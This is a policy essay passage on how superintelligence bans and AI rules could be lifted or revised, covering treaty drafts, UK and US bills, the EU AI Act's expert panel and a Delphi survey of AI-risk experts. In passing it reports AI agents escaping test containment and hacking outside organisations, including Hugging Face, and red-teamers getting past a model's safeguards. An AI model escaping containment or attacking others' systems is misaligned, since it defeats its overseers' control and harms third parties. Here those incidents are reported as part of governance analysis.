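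Even then, the two governments on the Council would decide whether to lift the ban. They could refuse even if every scientist agreed, or amend the treaty by mutual consent when hardly any did. The Council must invite all the parties to a review conference every three years, but it can ignore their recommendations. A researcher who thought the ban no longer served its purpose would have to persuade Washington and Beijing, much as a scientific adviser would. The draft turns the Statement's ban into law in great detail but makes the Statement's terms for ending it only advisory.

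### How a treaty could loosen

Finke (2026) addresses this neglected part of the problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes a treaty among the NATO countries and China that caps training computation and raises the cap in steps. Each step has a relaxation condition. A termination condition is a special case of a relaxation condition that ends the agreement.

Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specified how the parties would know the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. The texts mostly regulate early departure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any party end it after about 14 years with two years' notice, and Japan did so. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised a country's supreme interests,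 and the United States used that clause in 2002. North Korea invoked a similar clause in 2003 to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and many remaining members still do not accept that it has left.

Finke judges the conditions for relaxing a ban by four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and successful precedent. An accurate condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies work hard to meet it on paper or opponents of AI work hard to prevent that. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom signatories keep to act on their own assessment. If governments feared AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, he thinks they would put accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He rates seven approaches as follows.

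| What would loosen or end the treaty | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
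| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Expert consensus belongs under "progress in preparedness", a category that covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. Finke rates only this category high for accuracy. The rating applies to the category as a whole, though, and the accuracy of an expert council depends on how accurately it answers the question that the governments put to it.

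That question could be very broad. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement in force. It would make sense to keep the restrictions as long as they make extinction substantially less likely, though Finke's text states the reverse, presumably by mistake. He gives two reasons why a government might reject the council's verdict. It might weigh the risks differently, for instance by caring more about mass unemployment than the council does. Or the governments might collectively be more or less cautious than their experts. States that foresee such a conflict may see the council as a threat to their sovereignty and refuse to join.

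Asking the experts a narrower question would reduce the influence of their own values. In one version, which Finke compares to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, the signatories would publish a list of technical problems and the council would judge whether anyone had solved them. The problems might include proving mathematically that an AI system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or giving a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.

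A more practical condition would require a capable model to withstand people paid to break its safeguards. Finke describes one system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They got many harmful answers, but no tester succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had certified the system after the first trial would have misjudged the risk despite following its instructions correctly. Experts can agree more easily on narrow questions partly because those questions leave out much of what people are worried about.

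Finke would give governments, not an expert council, the final decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the governments' approval. If the governments could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement for another two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the time it has taken to build a leading AI data centre in the fastest case so far. Finke chose that period so that signatories could stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips to compete with them.

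The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice from a departing country, which must also give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The two plans differ even more in what happens when governments disagree. One veto keeps the limits in place under the draft treaty, whereas one refusal ends them under Finke's plan if an extension needs everyone's consent. He suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories might be enough, which would make a single refusal less powerful but require the other signatories to accept second-class status.

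### Two national bills

A country could pass a ban without waiting for a treaty. Campaigners and legislators have drafted laws to do this in Britain and the United States. Both drafts use expert knowledge, but neither lets expert consensus end the ban.

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for the United Kingdom. It defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system could go to prison for life.

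The bill also restricts "precursor skills", such as the ability to attack computer networks or manipulate people without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions to stop developers from materially improving these skills. Before doing so, the minister must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" setting out how a dangerous system might arise, why each precaution should help, and why the rules restrict no more than necessary. The minister must review this assessment at least every six months. An emergency direction to a particular developer lasts at most six months, but the minister can renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

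The frequent reviews therefore apply only to the precautions. No clause ends the prohibition, so only another Act of Parliament could do that. ControlAI's draft has no scientific panel either, although the minister must have regard to the best available evidence. Under the draft, an improvement in a precursor skill counts as "material" if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase. That person is hypothetical, so a court would presumably have to hear from real experts who disagreed and decide whose view counts under the law.

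The American bill also separates a permanent ban from rules that can change. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the forthcoming legislation on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition sets a lower bar than the Statement, because a system that only equalled people could meet it.

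The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a review process in place. The department would have an advisory board of AI experts. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The board's scientists could help write the rules needed to end the pause. Even if they all came to believe superintelligence was safe, the ban would stand until Congress repealed it.

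Sanders had used a similar design in his March 2026 bill on data centres. It would halt their construction until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026), so lawmakers would again decide when the restriction ends.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the September bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans control until January 2027, and it has not become law. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a phrase that fits a conditional prohibition better than the permanent one he was supporting.

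The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who usually favours stronger regulation, opposes the bill because it is permanent and the United States would act alone. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a pause, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. His condition for ending a pause resembles the Statement's, though he does not ask for a consensus.

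Another objection concerns the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that by the sponsors' own account AI systems already in use have such traits. If so, a law presented as a ban on a future technology would also apply to present systems. Its supporters would then need to show that present systems are dangerous too, because a consensus about superintelligence would not establish this.

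### Who would declare the consensus

Since none of these drafts gives scientists the final decision, nobody has had to specify how the Statement's consensus would work. The first step would be to choose the scientists. Finke suggests a council of AI safety experts. They have studied the problem most closely, but many of them entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous, so they would probably lift a ban later than AI researchers in general would. Researchers at AI companies know the newest systems best, but they also have the most to gain from ending the ban. The council would also need people from other disciplines, because someone who can tell whether a model follows its instructions may not know whether it would help a terrorist make a virus.

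The word "broad" is also hard to define, because the share of experts who consider a technology safe is different from the risk they see in it. Suppose that 90 members of a council of 100 put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and the other ten put it at one in ten. Ninety per cent agree that the technology is safe, which most people would call a broad consensus. Yet the average estimate is about 1%, nearly all of it from the ten dissenters. If all 100 members instead put the chance at 1%, they would be in complete agreement, but few people would call the technology safe.

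A law could deal with this by requiring both a minimum share of experts and a maximum level of risk. For example, 90% of the council might have to put the chance of catastrophe below one in 100,000. The first council would then lift the ban and the unanimous one would not. But setting the maximum means judging how much danger people should accept, and defenders of the advisory view don't want scientists to make that judgement. The Statement's second condition partly meets their concern, because scientists could report the size of the remaining risk and the public could decide whether to take it. However, the Statement does not specify how the public would decide, or which public, and a referendum in the United States could hardly give consent on behalf of India.

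Somebody then has to certify that the consensus exists. The UN's scientific panel cannot currently do this because it is not allowed to prescribe policy and has no threshold for agreement. A survey would be more transparent, but someone would have to choose whom to invite. Either way, the finding would be worth a lot of money. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing an agreement, whatever the condition's purpose, and warns that others may spend money to keep an agreement in force after AI has become safe. Both groups could try to influence an expert council by funding sympathetic research or offering its members future jobs.

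The certifier might also be wrong. The Statement's wording covers only the lifting of the ban. If new evidence ended the consensus a year later, a government could forbid further training but could not easily recover models that people had already copied. Raising a compute limit in steps, as Finke suggests, would reduce this problem. The council could approve a tenfold increase, study the resulting models, and withhold approval for the next increase if they behaved badly. This works only if the first dangerous model shows some sign of danger before it does irreversible harm.

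### What waiting is worth

Supporters of this view can reply that other laws already work this way. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and this requirement is not usually called a ban on medicine. The regulator sets a standard of evidence and appoints people to apply it, without waiting for every pharmacologist to agree. Lawmakers could do the same for superintelligence. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on developers, which is how Russell understands the Statement. It is less helpful on how to gather the evidence, because a drug trial puts only a limited number of volunteers at risk, while a trial of a system that might escape human control could endanger people who never agreed to take part.

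Supporters of this view can also argue that governments would be tempted to lift a ban too early, because each would like to reach superintelligence before its rivals. A condition that no government can interpret on its own would hold them to what they agreed when they were under less pressure. This is probably the best reason for involving experts in the decision and not just consulting them beforehand. But such a condition works only if governments give up some control, and the draft treaty lets the United States and China lift the ban whenever both want to.

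Much of the argument for waiting is that lifting the ban too soon may be impossible to correct, whereas if scientists are too slow to agree, people lose some years of benefits. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks.

The size of the danger does not by itself show how long to wait, however. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead today, and *q* the chance if they go ahead after another year of safety research. Let *D* be the damage a catastrophe would do, *B* the benefit of success, and *c* the cost of a year's delay, all measured on the same scale. The expected value of going ahead now is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pD*. The value of going ahead in a year is (1 − *q*)*B* − *qD* − *c*. Waiting is better when

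(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *D*) > *c*.

If a year of research cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, waiting that year is worth up to a hundredth of everything at stake, which is an enormous amount when the threat is to all of humanity. If the research has stalled, the risk stays the same and another year of waiting gains nothing, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The choice is then between accepting the present risk and giving up the technology for good. A consensus condition keeps the ban in place in both cases, so a government relying on it would need a separate way to find out whether scientists were still making progress.

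Delay could lose lives that a safe superintelligence might have saved, and those losses are irreversible too. It also carries the risk that somebody breaks the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. A government in that position could not simply wait for scientists to agree, because the secret project would continue in the meantime.

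## The view that lawmakers should bind and experts should be able to reopen the rules

A legislature can also write the rules itself and give experts a limited power to make officials reconsider them. The experts cannot impose or lift a ban, but officials must respond to their warnings. The main example in force is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopted in 2024.

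The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act uses this term more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does, to mean a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This includes help with building weapons and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer can argue that it is an exception. Training the model in the earlier example, which has 500 billion adjustable values, would take nine times that much compute.

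The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the Act requires the Commission to set up a panel of independent experts to support enforcement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. According to *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission invited applications in June 2025 and asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience. It appointed 60 members, the most the regulation allows, on 1 June 2026.

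At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Most members work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Bengio is a member, so he now has a part in the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report and the enforcement of EU law.

Panel members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. While serving, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interests that could seem to compromise them, including those of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The employment ban doesn't stop an expert from joining the panel straight after leaving an AI company, or from taking a job at one when the term ends.

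The panel shares control over its leadership and procedures with the Commission. Its members recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, but the Commission appoints them. The members adopt the panel's rules of procedure by simple majority, but the secretariat must first propose the rules and must agree to them. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat. The rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", which usually means that a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline.

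The implementing regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. It has no provision for recording minority opinions and does not require a vote count, so an alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 could look the same as a unanimous one. The panel could fix this in its own rules of procedure if the secretariat agreed.

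### How a qualified alert works

The panel's most formal power is the qualified alert. *Article 90* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the panel issue one when it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The second ground would cover a developer that had crossed the compute threshold without notifying the Commission. Requiring only reasoned suspicion suits this subject because proof may arrive too late.

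Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without the Commission's permission, but they do so unpaid, because the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. They may also have to rely on public evidence. To get information from a developer, a rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) needs the support of a third of the panel and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. The Commission appoints the rapporteurs, so a group working on its own initiative may not have one.

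Issuing the alert requires a majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a full panel, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, or move towards measures such as requiring the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Before using these powers, it has to inform the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. If it goes ahead, the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures.

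The AI Office may also do nothing. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and if the AI Office decides against using them, it closes the alert. The implementing regulation does not require it to explain why, even though it has to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information. The two weeks can also stretch, because they begin only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information before it decides. On the scale from advice to veto, an alert has slightly more legal force than advice, because the AI Office has to make a decision, but less than a duty to consider and give reasons.

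No qualified alert had become public by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions none in its account of the panel's work. An alert could exist without the public knowing, because the regulation does not name alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

The panel has nevertheless influenced enforcement. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. The Commission can open such inquiries without an alert, so the panel was useful here as an ordinary adviser. Nobody yet knows how the AI Office would treat an unwelcome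 alert.

### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion adjustable values on 8 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 4% below the threshold. The company releases the model in Europe in January 2028. It owes regulators the documentation that the Act requires for every general-purpose model, but the law does not presume systemic risk.

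In March, members of the panel find that the model breaks into test networks as reliably as much larger models do when it has longer to compute before acting. They propose an alert, arguing that the model poses a concrete risk. The alert passes with 33 votes in favour, 12 against and 15 members not voting. It would have failed with 30 votes in favour, even if no one had voted against it.

The AI Office evaluates the model and confirms the finding. Under Article 52 of the Act, the Commission can then designate the model as presenting systemic risk even though its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It has to weigh criteria listed in an annex, including the model's size, its training data, its test results, how independently it can act and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.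 The Commission might find that this model has few users but is unusually capable, and designate it on 1 June.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the duties that follow, which include assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against attack.

Six months later, on 1 December, the company may ask the Commission to reassess the model. It must offer "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. For example, it might have retrained the model to remove its ability to attack networks and had outside testers confirm this. The Commission has to take the request into account, but it can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the company has to wait another six months before asking again.

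A complaint that the panel misread its tests in March would probably not count as a new reason. The company would have to take that complaint to the EU's courts, normally within about two months of the designation. Judges tend to defer somewhat to the Commission on complex technical questions, so the company would do better to show a clear error than to reinterpret the same data.

The panel might also change its mind, for example if it discovered in September that its test networks had been unrealistically easy to attack. It could then tell the AI Office, and the implementing regulation allows it to correct or withdraw an alert, but the designation would remain until the Commission lifted it. The panel also has no counterpart to the qualified alert for formally warning that a duty has become unnecessary. The experts can formally reopen a decision only to seek more restriction, while the company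 has the formal right to ask for less.

This division makes some sense, because companies have an incentive to look for evidence that favours them. But a small developer may not be able to afford the tests it needs, and an independent scientist who thinks a designation is mistaken can only advise the Commission to lift it.

### How the rules themselves change

An alert concerns one model and does not change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To change the threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a binding rule made under a power the legislature has given it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The panel can advise that the threshold is out of date, but the Commission decides whether a change is necessary.

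The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the deadline by another three. An objection from either one stops the change. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 out of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority of national governments. Neither can replace the new number with one of its own.

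If nobody objects, the change becomes law. If the Commission decided on 1 March to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the new threshold could apply from June without a vote in Parliament. Disagreement is less likely to block a change than under the draft treaty's two vetoes, but a change can also take effect because legislators were too busy to oppose it. Parliament or the Council can revoke the delegated power at any time.

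Changing the Act itself requires new legislation. Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, the Commission must consider every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need amending. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years thereafter, proposing amendments if necessary. Parliament and the Council then decide whether to pass them.

Lawmakers amended the EU AI Act before its first full review. The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission proposed it only in November 2025 and that legislators hurried to finish before the duties took effect for high-risk systems, which are used in areas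 such as hiring, credit and policing. The Omnibus postponed most of these duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It also banned AI applications that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office a wider supervisory role.

None of the key changes that White & Case describes concerns the 10²⁵ presumption or qualified alerts. The Omnibus shows that the EU can revise a binding AI law in about eight months when its politicians want to. But they acted largely because technical standards were not ready and businesses wanted simpler rules, not because scientists had shown that legislators had misjudged the size of a risk.

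Many of the practical details are in a separate code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, academics and campaigners. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must do so another way. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the code where appropriate, and changes do not need a vote in Parliament.

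The code can also change in practice while its wording stays the same. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a single commitment, which requires companies to assign internal responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The report compares these requirements with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. The checklist is not law, but a company that ignores it should be ready to explain why. As a result, elected politicians have the least control over the rules that experts can revise most easily.

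California's Senate Bill 53, the milder law that Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, gives the legislature more control over revision. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions in light of new technology and scientific literature. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could check.

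Any change to the definitions still needs a new law. SB 53 also has no procedure for designating a dangerous model below its threshold, so the 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model in the example would not be covered even if experts found it dangerous. The yearly review makes legislators less likely to overlook an outdated number, but it does not commit them to act.

### The case for the design

Supporters can say this arrangement gives each question to the people best placed to answer it. Parliament and the Council decided that developers of the most dangerous general-purpose models should have extra duties, and voters can hold politicians responsible for that decision. Scientists are better than politicians at noticing when a model is more dangerous than its size suggests.

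A compute threshold also needs this kind of correction more than most rules do, because training compute is a disputed measure of danger. If the law relied on compute alone, a developer could stop just short of 10²⁵ FLOP and avoid the extra duties, however capable its model was. Designation can extend those duties to such a model, while other developers can still rely on a number they can calculate in advance.

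Because an alert has only a modest legal effect, it is also easier for the panel to act without full agreement. In its comments on the draft rules for the panel, the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement on Superintelligence, recommended a simple majority for alerts, and the final regulation requires one. A majority of 31 out of 60 would be weak grounds for banning a technology, but it is a reasonable basis for asking a regulator to examine a model. If the majority is wrong, the company loses some time answering questions. The 29 who disagreed can still say so publicly, within the panel's confidentiality rules.

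### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the design can point to how much the Commission controls. It chooses the panel's members and appoints its chair, decides whether the panel gets information from companies, and can close the panel's alerts. If the Commission feared a trade dispute with the United States, for instance, it could set aside a well-founded warning about an American model, and the implementing regulation would not require it to tell the panel why.

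The reply is that somebody accountable has to make the final decision, and that the panel has some protection. Under the regulation, the Commission can dismiss members for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. This justifies letting the Commission disagree with the panel, but not letting it do so without publishing its reasons. If the Commission had to publish its reasons for closing an alert, with trade secrets removed, it would still make the final decision but would find it much harder to ignore the panel for political reasons.

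The system was also slow to start. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that in July 2025 the Commission was counting on the panel's alerts to help it monitor AI models for a year, until the Commission's full powers took effect. The Commission then appointed the panel with only two months of that year left. It has to set up the panel only once, but the shortage of staff may last longer, and alerts are of little use without staff free to investigate them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites New York Times reporting that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. The same newsletter quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

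A more serious gap is that the Act may not cover some unreleased models. It generally exempts testing before release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the case has raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. If it does not, the panel may be unable to issue a valid alert about the models most likely to behave unexpectedly. The EU insists that the Act is powerful enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face heavy fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). That answers critics who think the penalties are weak, but it does not settle which models the Act covers, which only a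 court or an amendment could do with certainty.

AI companies could also influence the experts. The independence rule covers the experts but not their employers, so a professor whose university takes money from an AI company could still serve after declaring the funding. Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave few people who understand the newest models, and published declarations at least let outsiders look for bias.

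Companies may have more influence through the information they hold. In *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, Shrishak asked the Commission to remove references to trade secrets from the draft rules on the panel's access to data, arguing that the members' duty of professional secrecy was protection enough. The final regulation kept the references, so the AI Office must weigh a company's commercial secrets against the panel's need for evidence. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from rivals, some of whom may later employ a panel member, but the regulation already lets only the members working on a task see company data and requires the rapporteur to explain how the data will be protected.

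An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its backers include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. In the example, the figure of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would come from the company's own records, and a 5% undercount would be enough to hide a model that was over the threshold. The panel could catch this by testing what the model can do, but only if some members had a reason to check.

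## How far experts on AI risk agree

A law can use an expert consensus only if the experts agree about something the law can enforce. They might agree on present facts, such as whether criminals already use AI models to write malicious software. They might agree on the probability of a future harm, on how much risk people should accept, or on a remedy, such as which safety test a developer should run. Experts who agree on one of these can still disagree on the others.

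Advisers can report any of this, including the disagreements. A ban that ends when scientists consider a technology safe requires them to agree on how likely it is to cause harm and whether that probability is low enough. A law like the EU's AI Act depends more on agreed facts and tests.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of one another's anonymous answers in between.

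To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team tracked 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form, so their response rate is unknown. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and nine members reported working for a leading AI company.

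The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody took further measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies took "pragmatic" ones. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

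Without further measures, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons (21.5%), and for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With pragmatic measures, the estimates for both fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

These numbers are easy to misread because "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. An expert who expected a ruinous cyberattack with no deaths could give the same answer as one who expected an engineered plague. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless reported a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing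 harm that could kill millions. The panel did not estimate the chance of mass deaths separately, or the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen.

The averages also hide a wide spread. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but that range shows only how precisely the team measured the average. It can be used to estimate how far individual experts differed. About 120 panel members claimed expertise in this risk, and half the width of the interval is 4.75 points, so the standard deviation of their answers was roughly

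4.75 ÷ 1.96 × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points.

That is larger than the average. Since probabilities can't be below zero, most answers were probably below 21.5%, with a minority far above it. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts differed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record. They set no threshold for consensus on severity, so the study's best-known numbers are averages, not points of agreement.

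The team did set a threshold for agreement on the questions about vulnerability and responsibility. On a five-point scale, at least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and a majority had to match it exactly. The required majority is 60% in the main text but 50% in a supplement. By this standard the experts agreed, for most risks, that developers of general-purpose AI are highly or primarily responsible for addressing them.

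Agreement was much more common at the ends of the scale than in the middle. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference is arithmetic, because when the median is the top score, at least half the panel must have chosen it, which is close to meeting the second condition.

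The panel agreed less about priorities. When asked for the three risks that concerned them most, no more than 27% of the experts chose any one risk.

The study contains little about acceptable risk or remedies. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and they cite guidelines for dams, but they did not ask the panel what it would tolerate. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, says "experts point" to the need for stronger controls and enforceable rules. Many panel members are co-authors of the paper and presumably accept that conclusion, but the survey did not measure how many do. The team also did not ask which measures would work. They deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic" measures short, so each expert may have imagined a different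 policy.

### Why Delphi panels converge

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Khodyakov (2023) lists its main features as anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to the participants and a statistical summary of the group's answer. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. Khodyakov adds that people often use the resulting consensus in place of empirical evidence when none exists.

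Opinions usually move closer together from round to round. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports a "pronounced convergence of opinion" in most cases in RAND's early trials. But a panel can converge without learning anything. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The organisers tell them that the median is 10%, and each expert moves halfway towards it. The new answers are 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, from 58 points to 29, although nobody has offered a new fact. The median is still 10%, so if the true figure is 40%, the median is as far off as it was before.

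In experiments on group estimates, people who see others' estimates typically shift towards the common values, and a group that started out biased can then appear to agree on an answer far from the truth, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. However, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites studies in which seeing others' answers made groups more accurate, as well as studies in which it led to herding.

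*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* notes that the type of feedback experts receive can affect whether a panel reaches consensus. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts charts of the ratings, the written reasons behind them, and summaries of those reasons, some generated by AI. An expert who learned of a real incident from a colleague's comment, or found that she had misread a definition, had a good reason to change her answer. To save time, the team also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which probably discouraged some people from changing them. Researchers would have to examine why experts changed their answers to tell whether they had learned something or merely conformed.

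*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), published by RAND itself, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires and experiments. That criticism is too harsh for the AI study, which published its data and described its disagreements. But it is a fair warning to a legislature that might treat agreement in a third round as stronger evidence than disagreement in the first.

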